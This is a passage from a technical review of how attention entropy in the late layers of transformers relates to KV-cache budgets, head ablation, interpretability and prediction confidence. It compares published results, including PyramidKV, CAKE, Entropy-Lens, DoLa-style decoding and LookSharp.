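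With 32 layers and an average of 64 entries per layer, *K* is 2,048. The bottom layer receives 124.8 entries, and each layer above it receives 3.9 fewer, down to 3.2 at the top. The last five layers average 11 entries. Every layer also keeps the last eight tokens of the prompt, so the top layer can attend to about 11 tokens out of several thousand. Each head separately selects its other tokens, which are those that receive the most attention from the last eight.

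Cai and colleagues compare this method with SnapKV, which chooses tokens in much the same way but gives every layer the same budget, so the comparison mainly tests how the budget is divided among layers. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct with an average of 64 entries per layer. All but the last row come from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs.

| Task | PyramidKV | SnapKV | Full cache |
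|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tasks | 34.76 | 33.05 | 41.46 |
| TREC (classifying questions from examples) | 58.00 | 38.50 | 73.00 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 35.12 | 37.34 | 45.55 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several documents) | 23.76 | 28.35 | 35.87 |
| MuSiQue (several documents) | 16.17 | 18.17 | 22.35 |
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 14.18 | 9.09 | 29.75 |
| Passage retrieval | 69.50 | 69.00 | 69.25 |
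| Finding one sentence hidden in a long text | 92.9 | 62.0 | 100 |

The pyramid raises the average by 1.7 points, but about 70 per cent of that comes from TREC. Without TREC, the gain is 0.5 points. The pyramid does worse than equal budgets on all three sets of questions about several documents, the type of task that inspired the method.

The gain in finding a hidden sentence is harder to dismiss because it also appears in two other models. Accuracy rises from 43.9 to 80.5 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 76.2 to 99.6 per cent in Llama 3 70B. A model can evidently retrieve a single fact even when its last layers have access to very few tokens, as long as the lower layers have access to more.

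These results compare the value of a cache entry in a late layer with that of one in an early layer. When memory is extremely scarce, giving early layers more entries and late layers fewer often helps. But the model still scores 16 per cent lower than it does with a full cache, and all its layers have lost tokens, so the results don't show that the top layer needs only three entries. With an average of 2,048 entries, the way they are divided among layers hardly matters. The pyramid scores 41.49, equal budgets 41.35 and the full cache 41.46.

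### Measured concentration as a guide to the budget

If late layers need fewer tokens because their attention is narrow, setting each layer's budget according to how narrow its attention is measured to be should work even better. Cai and colleagues tried this, again with an average of 64 entries.

| How the budget varies between layers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Linear decline (PyramidKV) | 34.76 |
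| Geometric decline | 34.36 |
| Exponential decline | 34.23 |
| Equal budgets (SnapKV) | 33.05 |
| More for layers with higher attention entropy | 32.71 |
| More for layers with a higher Gini coefficient | 32.58 |

Allocating memory by entropy did worse than the fixed decline and slightly worse than equal budgets. Surprisingly, allocating it by Gini coefficient scored almost the same. A high Gini coefficient means concentrated attention, so giving such layers more memory should do roughly the opposite of the entropy rule. Unless the paper's description of the Gini rule is wrong, knowing how concentrated a layer's attention is helped little in deciding how much memory to give it.

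Entropy might be a poor guide for at least two reasons. It is the logarithm of the effective number of tokens, so a budget proportional to it would vary too little between layers. Layers with entropies of 2 and 4 nats have about 7 and 55 effective tokens, but the second would get only twice as many entries. Attention sinks also keep entropy low, even in layers whose output draws on many tokens.

Qin and colleagues had more success with measured attention in *CAKE*. They multiply a layer's entropy by the variance over time in the attention each token receives, using adjustable exponents to balance the two. A layer gets more memory if its attention is broad or if it keeps moving to different tokens. They argue against a fixed pyramid because both quantities vary considerably between layers, models and texts.

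Their comparison of allocation rules used Llama 2 7B with an average of 128 entries. Equal budgets scored 28.36, the pyramid 28.69 and their adaptive rule 29.29. Random budgets scored 28.3, give or take 0.2, so the pyramid was only about 0.4 points better than chance. With 1,024 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, the pyramid scored 47.69, slightly below SnapKV's 47.95.

The adaptive rule's success does not contradict the entropy rule's failure, since the adaptive rule also accounts for movement in attention and has tunable exponents. Ordinary entropy does not measure this movement. A head may attend to a single token at every position, but if that token keeps changing, the cache must hold all the candidates.

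### Final layers that need the whole cache

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Tells You What to Discard*, reached a different view of the last layers by examining heads individually. Their method, FastGen, looks for the smallest cache that preserves 95 per cent of a head's attention. It starts by keeping only special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker. If that isn't enough, it adds punctuation, then the tokens that have received the most attention so far, then recent tokens. If all of these together fall short, the head keeps its full cache.

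They applied this to nine layers of the 80-layer Llama 65B, using school mathematics problems. Most heads in the middle layers needed only special tokens, while more heads in the first and last layers needed the full cache. A pyramid-shaped allocation would give the last layers the smallest cache budgets.

Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that heads in the first and last layers tend to attend to all tokens. Some may, but a head that attends to only a few tokens at a time can also need the full cache if those tokens keep changing. For instance, it might look up whichever earlier number the current line of a calculation mentions.

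The two results may also describe different heads in the same layer. If most late heads use a sink and a minority read widely or selectively, the average over heads looks narrow, as in the maps by Cai and colleagues, while a count of individual heads shows the minority. The studies also used different models and prompts, so this remains a guess until someone applies both methods to one model.

### Cache tests on reasoning

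More recent tests give the pyramid less support. In *Information-Aware KV Cache Compression for Long Reasoning*, Kai, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested it on LongReason, a set of reasoning problems placed within texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. They used two Llama models, kept 40 or 20 per cent of the cache, and ran each model with and without written reasoning. SnapKV's equal budgets had the higher average in five of the eight comparisons and the pyramid in three, but no difference exceeded 0.9 points.

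They also tried varying the budgets in their own method, InfoKV, according to how uncertain the model's predictions were and how much each layer's states still differed from the final ones. Because late states are closer to the final ones, this rule tends to favour lower layers. On a test of following instructions, equal budgets did better in three of four comparisons:

| Model | Share of cache kept | Equal budgets | Varied budgets |
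|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25% | 59.70 | 55.82 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 12.5% | 58.60 | 57.67 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% | 60.07 | 61.18 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12.5% | 63.77 | 60.81 |

Kai and colleagues suspect that very uneven budgets compress some layers too much and make long reasoning unstable.

Long outputs also give small errors time to build up. In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) limited the cache to between 128 and 512 tokens while models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. With the weakest method, one model averaged 2,001 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with 1,727 with a full cache. One of its answers kept repeating the same reasoning without reaching a conclusion. A test that checks only the next token would miss this kind of failure.

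### Why an unnecessary head may still be doing something

If removing some attention heads doesn't change the answer, the model may have the same information from another source. Suppose heads in the middle layers put "Paris" ahead of "Lyon" by 3 logits, and late heads add another 2. Removing the late heads leaves a lead of 3, and removing the middle heads leaves a lead of 2 if nothing else changes. The answer is "Paris" either way, so each group looks unnecessary when tested alone, even though removing both would eliminate the lead.

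The late heads in this example do affect the output. The odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" are about 148 to 1 with them and about 20 to 1 without them. This difference does not show up in a measure that only counts correct answers, like the one Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used for capitals, but it would show up in the logits or probabilities.

Later heads can also compensate for missing ones, as they did when researchers disabled the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small. Skipping all attention above a chosen layer prevents this, but feed-forward layers may still compensate, and the information that earlier layers added remains. If skipping doesn't change the answer, that is therefore good evidence that late attention is not necessary for it, but weak evidence that late attention contributes nothing when present.

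### What an average can hide

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. After we remove late attention, 50 of those answers become wrong and 30 of the wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls only from 90 to 88 per cent, although at least 80 answers have changed. If the 50 failures all involve copying an unusual name from the prompt, the model may need late attention for that kind of question but not for most others.

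In the PyramidKV results, the effect of a smaller cache varies widely by task. Relative to the full cache, the average score falls by 16 per cent, but the score on Qasper halves and the score on passage retrieval does not fall. The published averages for skipped attention could hide similar differences between questions. These differences are worth looking for because, in traced circuits, a single late head can matter a great deal for one type of sentence.

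Rare effects are even harder to detect in ordinary text. If removing late attention raises the loss by 5 nats on 2 per cent of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by only 0.1 nats. A study would be more informative if it reported how many predictions change in each direction and how large the biggest changes are, and if it separately tested the prompts in which late heads attend to content words.

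### Do attention weights explain the output?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain why a model gave its answer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changed the output. For many inputs, Jain and Wallace also found a very different set of weights that gave almost the same prediction.

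Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights for one input at a time creates combinations that no trained model would produce. They also pointed out that an explanation can be valid without being the only possible one. They first tested replacing the learned weights with uniform ones. This barely reduced accuracy on some datasets, so those datasets could not be used to settle whether attention explains anything. On others, learned attention carried useful information about which words mattered.

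That first step is just as useful for late layers. If a model answers equally well with attention switched off in its late layers, the attention weights there can't explain why it got the answer right, however sharply they focus on a plausible word. If switching it off ruins the answer, as with Llemma, the weights might be informative, but we still need to know which tokens made the difference.

In a transformer, unlike in a network with one attention layer, a late head can attend to "Italy" after earlier layers have already determined the prediction "Rome". An attention map of the last layer would then seem to explain the prediction, even though the relevant attention occurred in an earlier layer.

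The cache tests offer some evidence that heavily attended tokens do matter. Liu and colleagues measured how much each compression method changed the attention weights on school mathematics problems. A version of SnapKV that also compresses the model's own output changed them least, followed by H2O, which keeps tokens that have received a lot of attention, StreamingLLM, which keeps the first and most recent tokens, and KNorm, which keeps tokens with short keys. Accuracy fell in the same order. With 128 cache entries, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 72 per cent on these problems with the SnapKV version, 37 per cent with H2O, 6 per cent with StreamingLLM and 0 per cent with KNorm, compared with 70 per cent with the full cache.

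Four methods are a small sample, and they differ in more than the attention they preserve. The pattern is also less clear in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not trained to reason at length. In that model, StreamingLLM did well on the same type of problem even though it changed the attention weights more than two of the other methods did. Because all these methods remove tokens from every layer, comparing them does not isolate the effect of attention in the last layers.

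Kai and colleagues come closer to testing the last layer's attention weights. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they ranked the tokens in 100 scientific articles by how much attention they received in the last layer from a window of recent tokens. They then removed highly ranked tokens from the cache and measured how much the model's later predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after. The effect of removing these tokens faded quickly with distance. Tokens that were hard for the model to predict had much more influence on predictions thousands of tokens later.

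Attention in the last layer can therefore help identify tokens that matter for the next stretch of text. But Kai and colleagues removed each token from all layers, so its influence may have come through attention in earlier layers. To test the last layer separately, they would have to hide the token only in that layer and compare the effect with that of hiding a random token, while leaving the attention sink in place.

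## Does narrow late attention go with a confident or correct prediction?

So far, the evidence from language models does not show that predictions are more confident or more often correct when the late layers in particular attend to only a few tokens. In one vision model, however, adjusting the parameters so that the last layer attends more narrowly improves accuracy on most kinds of damaged photograph.

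### Two different entropies

Output entropy applies the formula for attention entropy to the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, so it is low when the model is confident. The model can still be wrong when it is confident, for example when it gives a wrong answer a probability of 99 per cent.

The earlier example with "France" shows how far the two entropies can diverge. The head writes two numbers. The logit of "Paris" is their sum, that of "Lyon" is the first, and that of "Rome" is the second. Suppose these are the only possible next words and one head alone determines their logits. If it puts all its weight on "France", it writes (4, 0), which supports "Paris" and "Lyon" equally. Suppose instead that another head determines the logits, spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens in a longer text, such as "Louvre" and "Seine", and would write (4, 4) from any of them. It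 then writes (4, 4) overall, which gives "Paris" a logit of 8 and the other two words 4 each.

| | Head fixed on one token | Head spread over ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy (nats) | 0 | 2.30 |
| Logits of Paris, Lyon, Rome | 4, 4, 0 | 8, 4, 4 |
| Probabilities of Paris, Lyon, Rome | 0.50, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Output entropy (nats) | 0.74 | 0.18 |

With the narrow head, the output probability is split between two cities, while with the broad head almost all of it goes to one word. Confidence also depends on the length of the vectors. If the ten vectors were a tenth as long, the attention weights would be the same, but output entropy would rise to 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three words.

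In a real model, hundreds of heads and all the feed-forward layers contribute to the logits. Some narrow heads even reduce confidence. For example, the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small attends to a word that the model already predicts and lowers that word's logit.

The two entropies may still be correlated. A clear prompt could give a head an obvious token to attend to and also leave little doubt about the next word. In that case, narrow attention would accompany confidence without causing it.

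### Four small models on TruthfulQA

In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded both entropies while four models answered TruthfulQA questions, always choosing the most probable next token. The table compares the first fifth of the generated text with the last fifth. Its third column gives attention entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of tokens the model could attend to, a number that can be estimated from the published prompt and answer lengths.

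| Model | Attention entropy (nats) | Attention entropy / ln *n* (estimate) | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.45 → 2.12 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.87 → 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.05 → 2.62 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.77 → 2.05 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.53 → 0.002 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.53 → 2.25 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.25 → 0.50 |

Attention entropy rose in all four models, but output entropy fell in two and rose in the other two. Adeseye and colleagues conclude that broader attention does not directly determine confidence.

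Attention entropy rises partly because the text gets longer. Llama could attend to about 80 tokens in the first fifth of its answer and 370 in the last. After adjustment for length, attention broadens slightly in Llama, narrows in Gemma and DeepSeek, and hardly changes in Qwen. These changes do not match the changes in output entropy. Llama's predictions became more confident as its adjusted attention entropy rose, while Gemma's became less confident as its adjusted attention entropy fell.

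The figures may also describe a single question rather than the 790 in the benchmark. The paper calls the answer lengths averages, but the largest KV cache it lists for each model is exactly the size needed for one prompt and answer of the listed lengths. Llama's largest cache is 25.375 megabytes, which is exactly a sixteenth of a megabyte for each of 406 tokens. That size per token fits the model's design if each stored number takes four bytes. If 406 were an average over hundreds of answers, the largest cache would almost certainly be bigger. The results therefore show that the two entropies can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do.

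The paper also links entropy to truthfulness. DeepSeek had the lowest average output entropy and the highest share of best answers, at 21 per cent, while Gemma had the highest output entropy and hallucinated the most. But the four models differ in training, design and answer length, so comparing them can't show whether attention entropy distinguishes a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

These attention figures are all averages over layers, and the paper does not relate the entropy of any single layer to the output. In a separate profile, attention is narrowest at layer 25 of 28 in Qwen, but at layer 18 of 26 in Gemma, 3 of 16 in Llama and 1 of 28 in DeepSeek. Llama's last layer is among its five narrowest, but the layer before it is not. This fits what Chen and colleagues found in the base version of that model, where entropy rises in the late layers and falls at the last one.

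### Predictions that settle without attention

Some studies measure the entropy of the prediction across layers instead of the entropy of attention. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens after every layer and calculate the entropy of the resulting probabilities. They interpret a rise from one layer to the next as expansion, in which more words become candidates for the next token, and a fall as pruning.

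One check of this interpretation was to count the candidate tokens, meaning the most probable tokens that together hold 60 per cent of the probability. Across four models, changes in entropy correlated with changes in this count, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88. Neighbouring layers also shared many candidates, so when entropy falls, the model is usually shortening its list of candidates rather than replacing it with an unrelated one.

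The pattern depends on the model family. GPT models start with high entropy and gradually sharpen their predictions. Llama models start with low entropy, go through a long plateau of high entropy, and sharpen near the end. Within a family, the curves for small and large models line up if we plot them against relative depth.

A Llama model's predictions can therefore settle in the same layers where its attention narrows. But the calculation in *Entropy-Lens* uses only the residual stream at one position and the model's output layer, not the attention weights. A feed-forward layer could do all the pruning of candidate tokens while the heads attend broadly, or the heads could put their weight on an attention sink and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

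For each exam question in MMLU, Ali and colleagues also skipped the layers with the largest rises in entropy (expansion layers) or the largest falls (pruning layers), and compared the damage with that from skipping random layers. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In most of the Gemma models, skipping expansion layers also did more harm than skipping pruning layers, but Gemma-2-2B-it showed the reverse. Adding candidates was therefore usually more important than removing them, the opposite of what we would expect if the answer depended mainly on a final narrowing. The experiment skips whole layers, so it can't separate the effect of attention from that of the feed-forward part.

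The entropy profiles contain some information about whether an answer is correct. A simple classifier compared each new profile with the most similar profiles from its training questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher 67 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model and prompt, against 50 per cent by chance.

Near the output, predictions can also become more accurate but less confident. Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis*, applied the logit lens to three sizes of GPT-2, using 4,626 sentences of 40 tokens. The most probable token was right more often after each successive layer, but in the medium and largest models, average entropy rose slightly in the last one or two layers, which indicates lower confidence.

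Buonanno and colleagues suggest that the last layers spread probability over a wider set of plausible words. The logit lens can misread earlier states, so it may instead be making their predictions look more confident than they should. In either case, the last layers do not always make the output sharper.

### Broad attention and failure on divided texts

The strongest correlation between attention entropy and performance comes from *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied parallel context encoding. This method disrupts how a model normally processes text by splitting a long context into pieces and processing each without access to the others. Only the question at the end can attend to all of them. With *P* equal pieces, processing the context takes roughly 1/*P* of the usual attention calculations.

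Models trained on undivided text perform badly when the context is split into pieces. On a task of finding facts in 8,000-token contexts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.5 with the full context, 41 with eight pieces and 2 with sixteen. Attention at the question became broader as the number of pieces grew. On ordinary text, attention entropy correlated with perplexity at about 0.95, so broader attention went with worse predictions.

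That correlation compares experimental settings, not individual predictions. The two quantities would be correlated even if attention entropy did no harm, because splitting the text into more pieces increases both. Zhang and colleagues traced the broad attention to smaller attention scores, which is consistent with the shorter key vectors they measured, especially for the first tokens of each piece. These tokens act as attention sinks, so the question's tokens have many sinks to attend to instead of the usual one.

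The researchers tested whether the high entropy contributes to the failure by lowering it in two ways, without retraining. The first method gives all the pieces a shared opening, which restores a common sink. The wording of the opening hardly matters, and even line breaks can work. The second method adds up the five largest attention weights in each piece and lets the question attend only to the pieces with the highest totals. Both methods lowered attention entropy and improved performance, especially with many pieces.

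The results for the second method, with 64 pieces and 8,000 tokens, show that the narrowest attention is not always best:

| Pieces the question may read | Classifying from examples | Answering from retrieved documents | Finding facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 44.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 48.5 | 24.9 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 45.8 | 21.6 |
| Full context, undivided | 66.0 | 60.3 | 99.5 |

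Reading only one piece did worse than reading two on every task. Classification, which can require several examples, did best with five. Selection sometimes lowered entropy below that of ordinary full attention, but a large performance gap remained, so attention entropy cannot be the only problem.

Both methods change more than entropy. Selection removes irrelevant text, and a shared opening changes the states of the tokens that follow it. The shared opening may also lower entropy just by attracting attention weight to a sink. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the keys with those from the undivided text and kept the values from the separate pieces. Outside ordinary text prediction, this did not always beat their own methods, and they infer that the values matter as well as where attention goes.

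These experiments are evidence that unusually broad attention can be part of a failure. But they average entropy over all layers and heads, so they do not test whether late layers matter more than earlier ones. They also use an input format that was absent from the models' training data, so the relation may not hold for ordinary prompts.

### Using attention entropy to choose a layer

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, use attention entropy to improve factual accuracy. They start from DoLa, a method that compares the final prediction with one read from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown between the two. For a word *x*, its score is

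$$F(x)=\ln\frac{q_L(x)}{q_\ell(x)}$$

where $q_L$ is the probability after the last layer and $q_\ell$ the probability after the earlier one. DoLa excludes words that the last layer considers implausible.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. With invented numbers, the final layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, while an earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1. Their scores are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, so the method chooses "Canberra".

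At each token, DoLa chooses the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Sakai and colleagues instead tried the layer with the highest attention entropy and the layer with the lowest, computed from weights averaged over all heads. A validation step first limited the choice to one section of the stack. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of TruthfulQA questions for which the model ranked the best answer first, and the second is the percentage of probability it gave to all the correct answers combined.

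| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Highest attention entropy | Lowest attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 / 40.4 | 34.6 / 56.5 | 34.0 / 55.4 | 33.4 / 62.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 / 42.7 | 30.5 / 59.0 | 32.1 / 60.4 | 30.2 / 60.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.4 / 47.1 | 32.0 / 57.7 | 29.0 / 57.8 | 30.4 / 57.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 / 46.5 | 33.3 / 58.7 | 31.0 / 59.7 | 32.4 / 59.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 / 47.5 | 36.8 / 57.7 | 36.5 / 57.6 | 37.2 / 58.2 |
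| Mistral-7B | 30.8 / 48.0 | 35.1 / 56.3 | 35.0 / 56.3 | 35.0 / 56.3 |

On TruthfulQA, both rules usually did much better than ordinary decoding. The exception was LLaMA-33B, where the highest-entropy rule ranked the best answer first less often than ordinary decoding, and the lowest-entropy rule did so equally often. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model recognises the factually correct continuation of a text, each rule improved on ordinary decoding in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than on TruthfulQA.

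Choosing the layer with the lowest attention entropy and choosing the one with the highest give similar results in most models, and the same scores in Mistral-7B. If low entropy identified layers with better factual knowledge, the highest-entropy rule should have done clearly worse. Most of the gain therefore seems to come simply from contrasting two layers. Testing randomly chosen layers would show how much attention entropy contributes. The one large difference is in LLaMA-7B, where correct answers received 62.8 per cent of the probability under the lowest-entropy rule and 55.4 per cent under the highest-entropy rule.

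Even that result does not link narrow attention to correct predictions, because the method lowers a word's score more the more strongly the chosen layer predicts it. On TruthfulQA, the lowest-entropy rule mostly chose layers 22 to 30 of LLaMA-7B's 32. If anything, the method works there by correcting for what the model predicts at a layer with narrow attention. It changes only the output and leaves the attention weights as they were.

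### Sharpening the last layer of a vision model

*LookSharp* (Mali and Shelhamer, 2025) comes closest to testing whether narrower late attention improves predictions. It uses DINOv3-Base, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and attends to them much as a language model attends to tokens. A classification token, like the one in BERT, collects information from the patches, and a simple classifier uses that token's state to identify the object.

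The method is a form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model to new images without using the right answers. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) did this by lowering output entropy, which makes the model more confident. *AttenDence* (Mali, 2025) proposed lowering attention entropy instead, and *LookSharp* develops that idea.

For each batch of 128 images, the procedure has five steps:

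1. Record how much weight each head in the last layer gives to each patch when the classification token is reading.
2. Leave out the weight on tokens that are not patches, and rescale the rest so that it adds up to one.
3. Calculate the entropy of each head and average over the heads.
4. Adjust all the model's parameters by one small step that lowers this average.
5. Classify the images, then restore the original parameters.

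Averaging the heads' weights before calculating entropy worked less well. Mali and Shelhamer attribute this to specialisation among the heads.

The method was tested on 15 kinds of severe damage to ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of images the model classified correctly.

| Damage | No adjustment | Lower output entropy | Lower attention entropy | Lower both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
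| Average of 15 kinds | 47.5 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 33.9 | 42.4 | 47.6 | 44.2 |
| Defocus blur | 42.9 | 46.9 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 62.3 |
| Shot noise | 35.3 | 44.7 | 39.0 | 45.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.2 | 40.8 | 32.9 | 41.0 |

Lowering attention entropy alone improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 kinds of image damage. It helped most with blur and similar distortions, which also tend to broaden the model's attention. It slightly reduced accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, and on undamaged images accuracy fell from 83.6 to 83.0 per cent. Narrowing attention therefore seems to help mainly when damage has spread the model's attention too widely.

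In the unadjusted model, broader attention in last-layer heads also tended to accompany lower accuracy on damaged images. That is only a correlation, whereas the adjustment is an intervention aimed specifically at the last layer's attention. However, step 4 changes parameters throughout the model, so earlier layers may learn to produce clearer features, with sharper attention as a by-product. Lowering the softmax temperature in the last layer while keeping all parameters fixed would test the effect of sharpening more directly. Mali and Shelhamer chose the last layer because they consider its attention the most mature, and they leave adjustments to several layers for future work.

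The reported gains may also be somewhat too high, because *LookSharp* chose the learning rate using the same damaged images on which it reports accuracy. A later workshop version of the paper reports an improvement on a second collection, ImageNet-R.

### Does attention entropy add to the output probabilities?

A model's output probabilities already give a measure of its confidence without extra computation. Attention entropy would be useful as a warning of errors only if it contained information about errors that the probabilities don't.

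The vision model results give some reason to think narrow late attention might go with a confident or correct prediction. Lowering both attention entropy and output entropy worked better than lowering output entropy alone for all 15 kinds of damage, though the average gain was only about half a percentage point. This suggests that attention entropy gave a somewhat different signal for adjusting the model. It doesn't establish that attention entropy can predict which answers are wrong, because Mali and Shelhamer lowered it to adjust the model and didn't use it as a predictor.

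*Entropy-Lens* predicts errors from the entropy of intermediate predictions rather than from attention, and it does not compare the result with using the final probabilities alone. It makes a similar comparison only for recognising the type of task, where the classifier scored 90.5 with all layers and 76.8 with the last layer. Earlier layers can therefore contain information that the final output entropy lacks, though this may not help to detect wrong answers.

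A direct test of whether narrow late attention helps predict correctness would compare predictions made with the same confidence. Researchers could take 1,000 cases in which a language model gives its chosen answer a probability of about 0.7, and split them into halves by attention entropy in the late layers. If 400 of the 500 answers with the narrowest attention are right but only 300 of the others are, entropy helps predict correctness beyond what confidence does. If each half contains 350 right answers, entropy adds nothing at that level of confidence, even if narrow attention and correctness are correlated across all predictions. The prompts would need to be equally long, and the researchers would have to remove attention sinks before calculating entropy. Repeating the test with middle layers would show whether the result is specific to late layers.
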